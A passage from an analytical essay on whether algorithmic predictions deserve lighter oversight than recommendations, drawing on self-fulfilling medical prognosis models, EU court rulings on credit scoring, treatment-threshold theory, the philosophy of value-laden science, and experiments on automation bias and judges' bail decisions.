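A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, which is more dangerous because the records then seem to confirm the forecast. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe how this happens in medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

For example, suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a serious cancer and gives all of them a gruelling treatment. Of the 400 with a poor outlook, 30% survive for a year, but only 10% would survive untreated. Of the 600 with a better outlook, 80% survive for a year. A developer trains a model on these records, and it correctly forecasts survival of 30% for the first group and 80% for the second. The hospital then decides to spare patients the treatment if their forecast is below 50%, because it believes they are too ill to benefit.

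| | Everyone treated | No treatment if forecast is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among the 400 with a poor outlook | 120 | 40 |
| Survivors among the 600 with a better outlook | 480 | 480 |
| Share of the poor-outlook group who died | 70% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Eighty more people die each year, and the model's discrimination improves. A manager who looked at the AUC, or at how many of the patients with poor forecasts had died, would conclude that the model was working better than before.

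A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, since the model forecast 30% survival for a group in which only 10% survived. But the developer might respond by retraining the model on the new records. The forecast for the poor-outlook group would then fall to 10%, which would be correct for as long as the hospital withheld treatment. The model would be calibrated and discriminate well, and further retraining would not change it. The new records would not show that treatment could have helped, because nobody in that group would be receiving it. The pneumonia records that Tal discusses had the opposite fault, since intensive care had made asthma look protective.

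Monitoring can also count against a useful model. If nurses' visits cut readmissions from 40% to 20%, a model that forecast 40% will look badly calibrated a year later. If a model stays calibrated after a hospital starts acting on its forecasts, and the mix of patients is the same, then average outcomes have not changed at any forecast level. A regulator who required makers only to monitor accuracy after release could therefore withdraw the useful readmission model and keep the harmful cancer one.

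A better test would randomly assign some hospitals to use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those at other hospitals. Developers could also forecast each patient's outcome with and without treatment, although they would need data in which similar patients had received different care. Software that looks for tumours has less of this problem, since telling a woman she has cancer does not change whether she had it on the day of the mammogram. This difference complicates the case for graded oversight, which puts detection and forecasting at the same level.

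### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

European courts have had to rule on whether producing a forecast can itself be a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies businesses with information about people's creditworthiness.

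SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but said that the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it merely sent information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions about contracts.

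That argument has some force. By the working definitions, the score is a prediction, not a recommendation, because it doesn't favour either lending or refusing. Two banks could reasonably respond differently to the same score, since one might be more willing to take risks. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ took the matter to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to read Article 22.

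In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Article 22 has three conditions:

1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
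2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. The Court applied this to SCHUFA's calculation, which was automated profiling, and not to whatever the bank did afterwards.
3. The effect on the person has to be legal or similarly significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court also worried that splitting the work between two companies would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have that information.

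As a result, the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless it falls under one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was good enough, which that court seriously doubted. (The EU AI Act separately treats most credit scoring as a high-risk use.)

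Oddly, the ruling makes the legal duties of companies like SCHUFA depend partly on what their customers do, and the companies may not know how heavily each customer relies on a score. The Court didn't say where strong reliance begins, although refusal in almost all cases is clearly enough. An agency could require lenders by contract to consider other evidence, but this would not help applicants much if loan officers went on following the score.

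### What the person can find out

The follow-up case was about what such a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but the score it gave her indicated very good credit.

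An expert appointed by a court in Vienna wanted the agency to disclose the formula, CK's data and the value it had assigned her for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this right, because most people could not understand it. Telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company says that the information is a trade secret, it has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

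This is useful to someone in CK's position. She might discover that the agency had an old address for her, or that moving to another district would have changed her score. The agency would also have to explain why the score it disclosed differed from the one behind the refusal. But explaining how a forecast was made doesn't show whether it was good. For that she would need to know how many people with her score had paid their bills, and the agency may know this only for people who got a contract. Since the operator turned CK down, nobody will find out whether she would have paid the €10.

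### Has the digital omnibus changed Article 22?

Article 22 had not changed as of early December 2026. The European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states had dropped the change from a first compromise draft.

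Part of the idea had returned by June in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of the member states' position. Under its explanatory passage on the exception for contracts, an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed their position in October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the Parliament expected to settle its own in February, and negotiations between the two can begin only after that.

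A change along the lines of the June draft would make some automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not overturn the CJEU's view of what a decision is. A score that lenders relied on heavily would still fall under Article 22, and people subject to a decision under the contract exception would keep the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

### The same number in two settings

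Premise 1 of the argument for graded oversight was that one can tell the kinds of output apart by looking at them. Suppose SCHUFA tells two lenders that the same applicant has a 62% chance of repaying a loan. One lender's software automatically rejects anyone below 70%. At the other, a loan officer reads the figure alongside payslips and a rent history, and often lends to people with lower scores. On the CJEU's reasoning, producing the number is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. One would have to look at what the lenders do to discover this, because the number and the SCHUFA model behind it are the same in both cases.

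A defender of graded oversight could reply that officials should sort outputs by function rather than appearance. That would fit the SCHUFA judgment, but the defender would have to give up premise 1 as stated. A developer also couldn't always know which duties apply until customers start using the product, so some duties would have to fall on the customers.

The Court's reasoning might also extend to measurements. If a European insurer automatically refused to pay for a defibrillator whenever software put the ejection fraction above 35%, it would be relying on that measurement as heavily as the banks relied on SCHUFA's scores. A patient who asked how the software arrived at 36% could be in OQ's position, with an insurer that could not explain the figure and a software company that said it had only supplied a number.

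## What a recommendation adds to a prediction

The forecast gives the heart patient an 18% chance of going into hospital or dying within a year. To turn it into advice for her cardiologist, someone also has to estimate what each available action would cause, and then decide how good or bad those results would be. Either step can go wrong, and comparing the 18% with what happened to similar patients would not test either of them.

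### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how sure they need to be. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p and no further test is available. If she has the disease, treatment leaves her better off by an amount B. If she doesn't, treatment leaves her worse off by H, because of side effects, for example. Treating is the better choice on average when

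p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The threshold is low when failing to treat a sick patient would be much worse than treating a healthy one. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Pauker and Kassirer later allowed for further tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). This gives two thresholds, and testing is the best choice when the probability of disease falls between them, so a recommendation to order another scan also depends on weighing harms and benefits.

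Suppose the cardiologist is considering a drug for the heart patient, and let p be her chance of hospitalisation or death without it. If H is one-ninth of B, the threshold for p is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, so at p = 18% she should take the drug. If H is one-third of B, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3) = 25%, which is above her risk, so she should not take it.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula was for an uncertain diagnosis, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited*. For a future event that treatment might prevent, they derive

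threshold = harm of treatment / relative risk reduction.

The relative risk reduction is the share of events that the treatment prevents, and the harm is measured on a scale where the event counts as 1. The two formulas agree if B is the average gain, after side effects, for people who would otherwise have had the event. The table uses invented figures to show how a ratio of 1:9 or 1:3 could arise.

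| | Share of events prevented | Harm of treatment | H:B | Threshold | Advice at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% | 0.05 | 1:9 | 10% | Take it |
| Drug B, which works less well | 20% | 0.05 | 1:3 | 25% | Don't take it |
| Drug A, for a patient who minds the side effects more | 50% | 0.125 | 1:3 | 25% | Don't take it |

The first two rows differ in a fact about the drugs, which a clinical trial could establish. The third differs from the first only in how much a particular patient minds feeling dizzy, and a trial cannot establish how much she ought to mind. When software displays "start drug A", its recommendation depends on both the fact and the preference. A regulator reviewing it would need evidence about the drug's effects as well as the forecast's accuracy, and would have to ask whose preferences the recommendation is based on.

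### Risk under usual care

In this calculation, p is the patient's risk without the drug, but most models do not estimate that because they are trained on records that include treated patients. Suppose people like the heart patient have a 24% risk without the drug and 12% with it, and that half of those in the records took it, regardless of their risk. A perfectly calibrated model will predict that 18% of such people will go into hospital or die. If the threshold is 20%, a doctor who compares it with the 18% will withhold a drug that the patient should have.

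A "risk" can mean at least four things, as van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prediction meets causal inference*. It can be the chance of the event whether or not the patient later starts treatment, the chance of either the event or treatment, the chance of the event happening before treatment, or the chance of the event if the patient never has the treatment. They conclude that only the last can inform a decision to start treatment. It is also the hardest to estimate, because researchers have to adjust for whatever influenced both doctors' treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

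British GPs use a model called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and help decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers did not account for statins that people started during the follow-up period. A person's score may therefore be low partly because similar people started taking the drug that the doctor is now considering. In 2021 *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* reported that national guidelines suggested considering statins above a score of 10%. A person who scored 9% could have scored above 10% if the model had assumed no statins.

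Developers cannot fix this just by adding treatment to the model as an input. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) show why in *The risks of risk assessment*, using a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the user changes only the tablet entry, to say that she doesn't take them, the predicted risk falls to 8%. The tablets are very unlikely to be harming her. The difference probably arises because people on tablets had a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk but was not included in the model.

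The same paper cites a review of 58 studies of models that predict how patients fare on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it. Such models contain no information about how any patient would have fared without the machine.

The heart patient's doctor needs two forecasts, such as a 24% risk without the drug and a 12% risk with it. Randomised trials are the cleanest source for these, though they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) argues that having the risk under each option can help a clinician and patient talk through the decision. The two forecasts give them an estimate of the drug's effect and leave them to decide how much that effect matters. The pair is still a prediction by the working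 definitions, but it needs much stronger evidence than the original 18%. A regulator who graded oversight by output type would therefore put two very different claims in the same class.

### Can a probability be free of values?

One argument for lighter oversight of predictions is that a probability is a neutral fact, and values are involved only when someone recommends an action. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can separate facts from values.

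In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want stronger evidence that a medicine does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. With software that reports "cancer" or "no cancer", someone likewise had to decide how much evidence was enough for each answer.

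An obvious reply is that scientists should report only the probability, a view Jeffrey (1956) defended in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that might go to children or to pet monkeys. A vet could reasonably accept a risk that a children's doctor could not, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would suit them both. If the laboratory reported a probability instead, each could apply their own threshold.

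Jeffrey's argument is probably the best philosophical support for overseeing probabilities more lightly, but it assumes that the people who receive them can work out how to act on them. From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin gave schools a score for each pupil's risk of dropping out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did. Teachers were therefore free to apply their own values, but they had little help in working out what would keep a particular child in school.

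Rudner had also anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, which could also be mistaken. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, although he counted Rudner's point among the weightiest objections to his view. Developers face the problem in practice. A developer whose two best models put the heart patient's risk at 15% and 21% has to decide what the screen will show, and might prefer the higher figure because she thinks missed patients matter more than needless treatment. If Rudner is right, regulators should not exempt probabilities on the ground that they are value-free. They could still hold that recommendations involve more value judgements, or more important ones, than probabilities do.

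Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they have a result. One of her examples is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling the borderline slides harmless rather than cancerous makes dioxin look safer, which saves industry money but may expose the public to more of it. Douglas argues that scientists who can foresee such consequences have to weigh them.

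Software that detects cancer often learns from slides that pathologists have labelled, so its probabilities depend on how they labelled borderline cases. A doctor who sees "70%" cannot tell whether they tended to label those cases as cancer. The heart patient's 18% depends on whether the developer counted a night under observation as a hospital stay. On Douglas's view, a regulator would need to ask how developers made such choices even if their software never recommended anything.

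*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that critics of the ideal assume scientists have to give plain answers. Scientists could report a range, repeat the analysis under different assumptions, or say only that something is possible. Douglas had objected that deciding whether an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough is itself a value judgement. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic", which policymakers rightly take for granted. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidance links the precision of a finding to the state of the evidence. Where scientists cannot justify a probability, they might give a range or an order of magnitude, or report that they understand a process poorly.

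Betz's critics doubt that this works in practice. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to translate its claims for its audience. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers cannot avoid value judgements because of the form in which they have to report results. For example, if an adviser has to choose between "likely" and "very likely" and her view falls between the two, she has to round it up or down.

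Betz seems right that enough hedging can remove most of the value judgements, but it can also remove much of the usefulness. It is more honest to report "between 10% and 30%, depending on what counts as a hospital stay" than "18%", but a doctor whose threshold is 20% cannot use that range to decide. His defence would support treating a probability as neutral only if the developer had disclosed its uncertainty and the assumptions behind it, so a bare 18% would not qualify. Even the two philosophers most sympathetic to neutral reporting therefore give regulators no reason to treat every probability as neutral.

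### Labels, rankings, alerts and defaults

A screen can also push a doctor towards an action without telling her to do anything. *Directiveness* is how strongly an output pushes its reader toward one action, whatever words it uses. It often depends on a threshold that someone else has chosen. One can run the formula backwards to find the valuation that a threshold t implies:

H / B = t / (1 − t).

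A hospital that acts whenever a patient's predicted risk is above 20% in effect treats needless action as a quarter as bad as a missed chance to help. It may have chosen 20% only because it was short of nurses, without considering whether that ratio was right.

*Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes Purdue University's Course Signals, which used a traffic light to show students their chance of succeeding in a course. Whoever configured the system had to decide the lowest chance that would still show green, and a student could not tell from the colour alone whether she had narrowly missed green.

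*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) tested a model that predicts hospital deaths among intensive care patients with serious brain conditions. Among patients from outside the data used to build the model, nearly 70% of those it classed as high risk survived to discharge. The researchers presented the high-risk threshold as descriptive and warned against using it to limit or withdraw treatment. The warning is sensible, but a doctor who saw only a red "high risk" label could easily take it as a reason to give up on the patient. Adding "for information only" to the label would not tell her that most patients classed as high risk survived.

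Designers can show more than a single score. The child-protection tool in *Better Together?* (2025) displays the highest score among the children in a referral most prominently, which itself steers the worker. But it also shows each child's score and a chart of how often children with each score enter foster care within two years. A worker can therefore check the foster-care rate for a score of 17 and see that another child in the same family scored 15.

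A ranked list needs a threshold, because someone has to decide how far down it to go. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (2026) reports one model's results at different thresholds. Flagging the 20% of patients at highest risk caught 44.5% of those who went on to have an attack, and about 14% of the flags were correct. Flagging only the top 1% raised the share of correct flags to 29.5% but caught only 4.6% of the patients who had attacks. A nurse who receives the finished list may not know that a clinic manager chose the threshold.

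The order of a list also reflects a judgement. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) distinguishes tools that identify the riskiest cases from those that identify the most responsive. Suppose a nurse's visit would cut one patient's risk from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%. A list ordered by risk puts the first patient on top, although the visit would reduce the second patient's risk by five times as much. The developer usually chooses the criterion, and nurses can't infer it from the names on the list.

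If the hospital's software alerts doctors only to risks above 20%, the cardiologist will see no alert for the heart patient, whose risk is 18%. She may take that as reassurance, even though she would have thought an 18% risk worth acting on. The vendor or the hospital set the level, and unless they display it, she may not realize that a patient without an alert could have a risk of 18% as well as 2%. An explicit recommendation not to treat would at least give her something to disagree with.

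In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of child abuse and neglect. *AI Mismatches* (2025) explains that a score above a certain level leads to a mandatory investigation unless a supervisor overrides it through a separate process. The tool's output is a prediction, but the county's rule makes investigation the default. Supervisors can see this default and resist it, but doing so takes extra work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that workers' overrides reduced racial bias in the tool's decisions, and other research arguing that its developers' design choices amount to policy made outside democratic oversight. Medical software that offers a doctor only one option can similarly steer the doctor toward that option, and how to treat such software has been a question in American medical device law.

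The county's second model, Hello Baby, also predicts maltreatment, but a high score leads only to an offer of early support, which the family can refuse. As with SCHUFA's credit scores, the effect on people depends on what the recipient of the score does with it.

The heart patient's cardiologist might see either of two screens. One displays the message "Start the drug. Her risk without it is 24%, and we advise treatment above 10%." The other shows only a red dot. The first is a recommendation by any definition, but the cardiologist can check the 24%, ask where the 10% came from, and reject the advice if her patient dreads the side effects. The red dot could come from the same calculation, and if a regulator classed it as a mere prediction, developers could reduce their duties by hiding the threshold.

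## Whether people catch fewer errors in recommendations than in information

Premise 2 of the argument for graded oversight is that errors do more harm, or people catch them less often, as outputs move from measurement to recommendation. For example, a cardiologist who reads "Start the drug" may prescribe it without asking where the advice came from. Psychologists have been testing whether people catch fewer errors since at least 1990, at first with pilots and simulated military tasks. More recent studies have involved clinicians and judges who use algorithms.

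### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking, either by following its output or by missing what it fails to flag. Acting on a wrong output is an *error of commission*. The cardiologist would make one if the software traced the heart's chamber badly and she followed its advice to refer the patient for a defibrillator, even though the pictures on her screen showed a stronger heart. Failing to act because the system gave no warning is an *error of omission*. She would make one if the software failed to flag a dangerous scan and she never opened it.

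Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of this tendency. The article mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations" without ranking the two (reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*).

A doctor who refers the wrong patient might have done so without any software. To blame the software, researchers need a comparison group that worked unaided:

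extra errors = P(mistake | wrong output) − P(mistake | no output).

Premise 2 predicts that this difference is larger when the output is a recommendation.

### Pilots, targets and wrong advice

In an early test, *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), participants identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decided whether to engage them. Some had an aid that identified each aircraft as friendly or hostile, some had one that only recommended what to do, and others got both. The aid's mistakes hurt performance more among people given only recommendations than among those given only the identification. A likely reason is that someone told only that an aircraft is hostile still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit.

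Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots on 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, particularly with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

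That directly supports premise 2, although with nine pilots in a group, one unusually careless pilot makes up 11% of the group. The experiment also shows that wrong information misled people. A regulator who read only the conclusion might think a status display was safe, but pilots would have been better off ignoring a faulty one.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that the difference between the effects of wrong information and wrong advice depends on how often the aid is right. Their 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated command post. One aid supplied only information, and three others recommended decisions in different ways. When the aids were right 80% of the time, their mistakes reduced accuracy more with the three decision aids than with the information aid. When the aids were right 60% of the time, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds.

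So a regulator can't assume that recommendations are always riskier than information by the same amount. In this experiment the extra risk appeared with the more reliable system, perhaps because participants had learned to trust it. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but its users might miss a larger share of them.

### When the aid stops working

The number that seems to support premise 2 most strongly comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who were among the researchers behind it, defend it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" means degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine takes over and how far along the task it goes. The lumberjack effect is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people performed better while it worked, but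 when it failed they performed worse and knew less about what was going on.

The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Across nine experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance after a breakdown was −0.34. It was −0.90 in the experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for selecting a decision, the second and third stages of the four-stage model. This stronger correlation suggests that moving from information to advice is unusually dangerous.

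Six experiments crossed that boundary, but only two measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and reported one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). A "breakdown" meant that the aid stopped working and people had to do the task by hand, which is a different problem from wrong advice. A driver whose satnav goes blank knows she has to find her own way, but if it sends her down the wrong road, she may not realise it for miles.

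The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, which is how well people know what is happening. The overall correlation between automation and situation awareness was −0.29. Of the 11 experiments that reported situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The −0.90 is therefore evidence about people losing track of a task, but only weak evidence about how many errors they catch in advice.

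Most participants were also students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Crews ran test procedures with software that did more of the work in some conditions than in others. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not perform worse, and they scored higher on the researchers' measure of awareness.

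Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed, not the software. Working software that helps people manage a fault should not make them worse at managing it. They add that the study had only eight crews in each arrangement of the conditions and did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation. The objection about the valve is a good one, but it doesn't support premise 2, since an aid that switches itself off isn't giving wrong advice either. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and call its application to such settings an open issue.

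### Police or medical help

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment that changed little except the wording of the output. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

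About a fifth of the participants had no AI. The others saw output from either a fair or a biased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers made the biased version by training the model further on about 2,000 short sentences, after which it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as to call for police help. Others saw only a message that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, or no message if it had not.

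The table shows how strongly people followed a suggestion to call the police. An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| | Clinicians, fair model | Clinicians, biased model | Lay people, fair model | Lay people, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Flag | 1.57 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Suppose a clinician would call the police about a certain man 30% of the time if the biased model recommended medical help. Her odds of calling are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 2.82 raises them to 1.21, a 55% chance.

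Without AI, neither group was detectably more likely to call the police on African-American or Muslim men. When the biased model made recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high when the summary mentioned that the man was Muslim. When the model gave flags instead, the figures were 1.12 and 0.79, neither distinguishable from no effect. In MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam attributes the difference to instructions leaving little room for doubt, while descriptions leave people room to interpret them.

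This is probably the best evidence that wording matters. Under the experiment's instructions, a risk of violence was the only reason to call the police, so the flag and the recommendation had nearly the same practical meaning, yet people responded to them differently. But participants who saw recommendations got a message about every call, while those who saw flags got nothing when the model favoured medical help, so the amount of text may account for some of the difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals also suggests that, among clinicians, the difference for race (1.54 versus 1.12) could easily be due to chance, while the difference between 1.49 and 0.79 probably isn't.

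It is less clear whether flags helped anyone catch errors. Lay people ignored flags from both the fair and the biased model, so they weren't telling good output from bad. Clinicians followed the fair model's flags and ignored the biased model's, which looks more like judgement. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model suggested calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. That may be right, although the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline significant. The experiment also had no correct answers, so it could measure unequal treatment but not count wrong decisions.

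### Kentucky adds advice to a score

In most courts that use algorithms, the score and the advice arrive together, so researchers can't tell which one influenced the judge. Kentucky introduced them at different times. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 cases there from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, the state used the same checklist to score each arrested person from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or being rearrested. A court officer phoned a judge, described the case, and could say whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). The judge then decided within a few minutes whether the person had to post money to leave jail.

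From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The share of low- and moderate-risk people released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk people.

The recommendation didn't cause all of that rise, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright finds that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for people near the line between moderate and high risk. As another check, Albright looked at people with minor charges and no risk factors. Judges hardly need a checklist to see that these people are low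 risk, but lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

The risk labels, which are predictions, may have influenced judges about as much as the recommendation. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 points more likely to be lenient just below the high-risk line than just above it. Part of that gap may reflect earlier felony convictions, which were more common above the line, and the estimate is imprecise. After the law the gap was 12.7 points, so the recommendation added 6.2. If much of the original gap came from judges being told "moderate" instead of "high", the results would fit the idea of directiveness better than a ranking by output type.

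Risk-assessment tools can influence judges without reducing the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because Albright counted whether a judge's first decision required money, and some people who have to post money do so and go home.

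The judges' greater leniency also can't be called a failure to catch errors, because the state apparently wanted more people released and the judges went along with that. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. The state could have set the cutoff at a score of 4 instead of 14 to match what judges were already doing.

Research on sentencing guidelines comes closer to a test with real errors. Albright describes work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) that used cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences that judges gave. This shows that judges in real courts fail to catch some wrong recommendations, but not whether they would more readily have noticed an error in a criminal record or risk score.

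### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

P(misconduct if released) × blame for it > P(jail if money is required) × cost of jailing someone.

Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of misconduct and puts the blame for it at 10. Requiring money would lead to jail 40% of the time, and she puts the harm of jail at 2. The expected blame from release is 1.0 and the expected harm from requiring money is 0.8, so she requires money. If the law recommends release, she can say that she followed it, and the blame might fall to 7. The expected blame is then 0.7, so she releases the person, even though her estimate of the risk has not changed.

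If recommendations worked only by informing judges, the Kentucky law should have had no effect where judges already knew the risk level, so the increase counts against that explanation. It doesn't establish that blame was the reason, since judges may also have deferred to the legislature or wanted to avoid explaining an override. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's website, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly as a change in the cost of certain decisions. Kentucky's recommendation also came from a statute, which has more authority than a message from a vendor, so the result may not predict how a hospital's doctors would respond to software.

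Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Some New York judges told their courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist described how hard it was to let someone go after an algorithm had rated the person high risk. The therapist's example involved a prediction. If a patient with a 70% risk of suicide goes home and dies, people will ask why the therapist ignored the number, even if the software gave no advice.

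Elections offer a rough test because they make visible mistakes riskier for judges without changing the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. This fits the blame explanation, although judges who wanted to look tough might have detained more high-risk people even without a recommendation.

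The right kind of oversight depends partly on why people follow wrong recommendations. If the cause is automation bias, they probably don't notice the error. A doctor who is worried about blame may notice it and follow the advice anyway. Training her to spot errors would then do little good, and she might instead need a rule that protects doctors who depart from the software for a documented reason.

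### Following less is not the same as catching more

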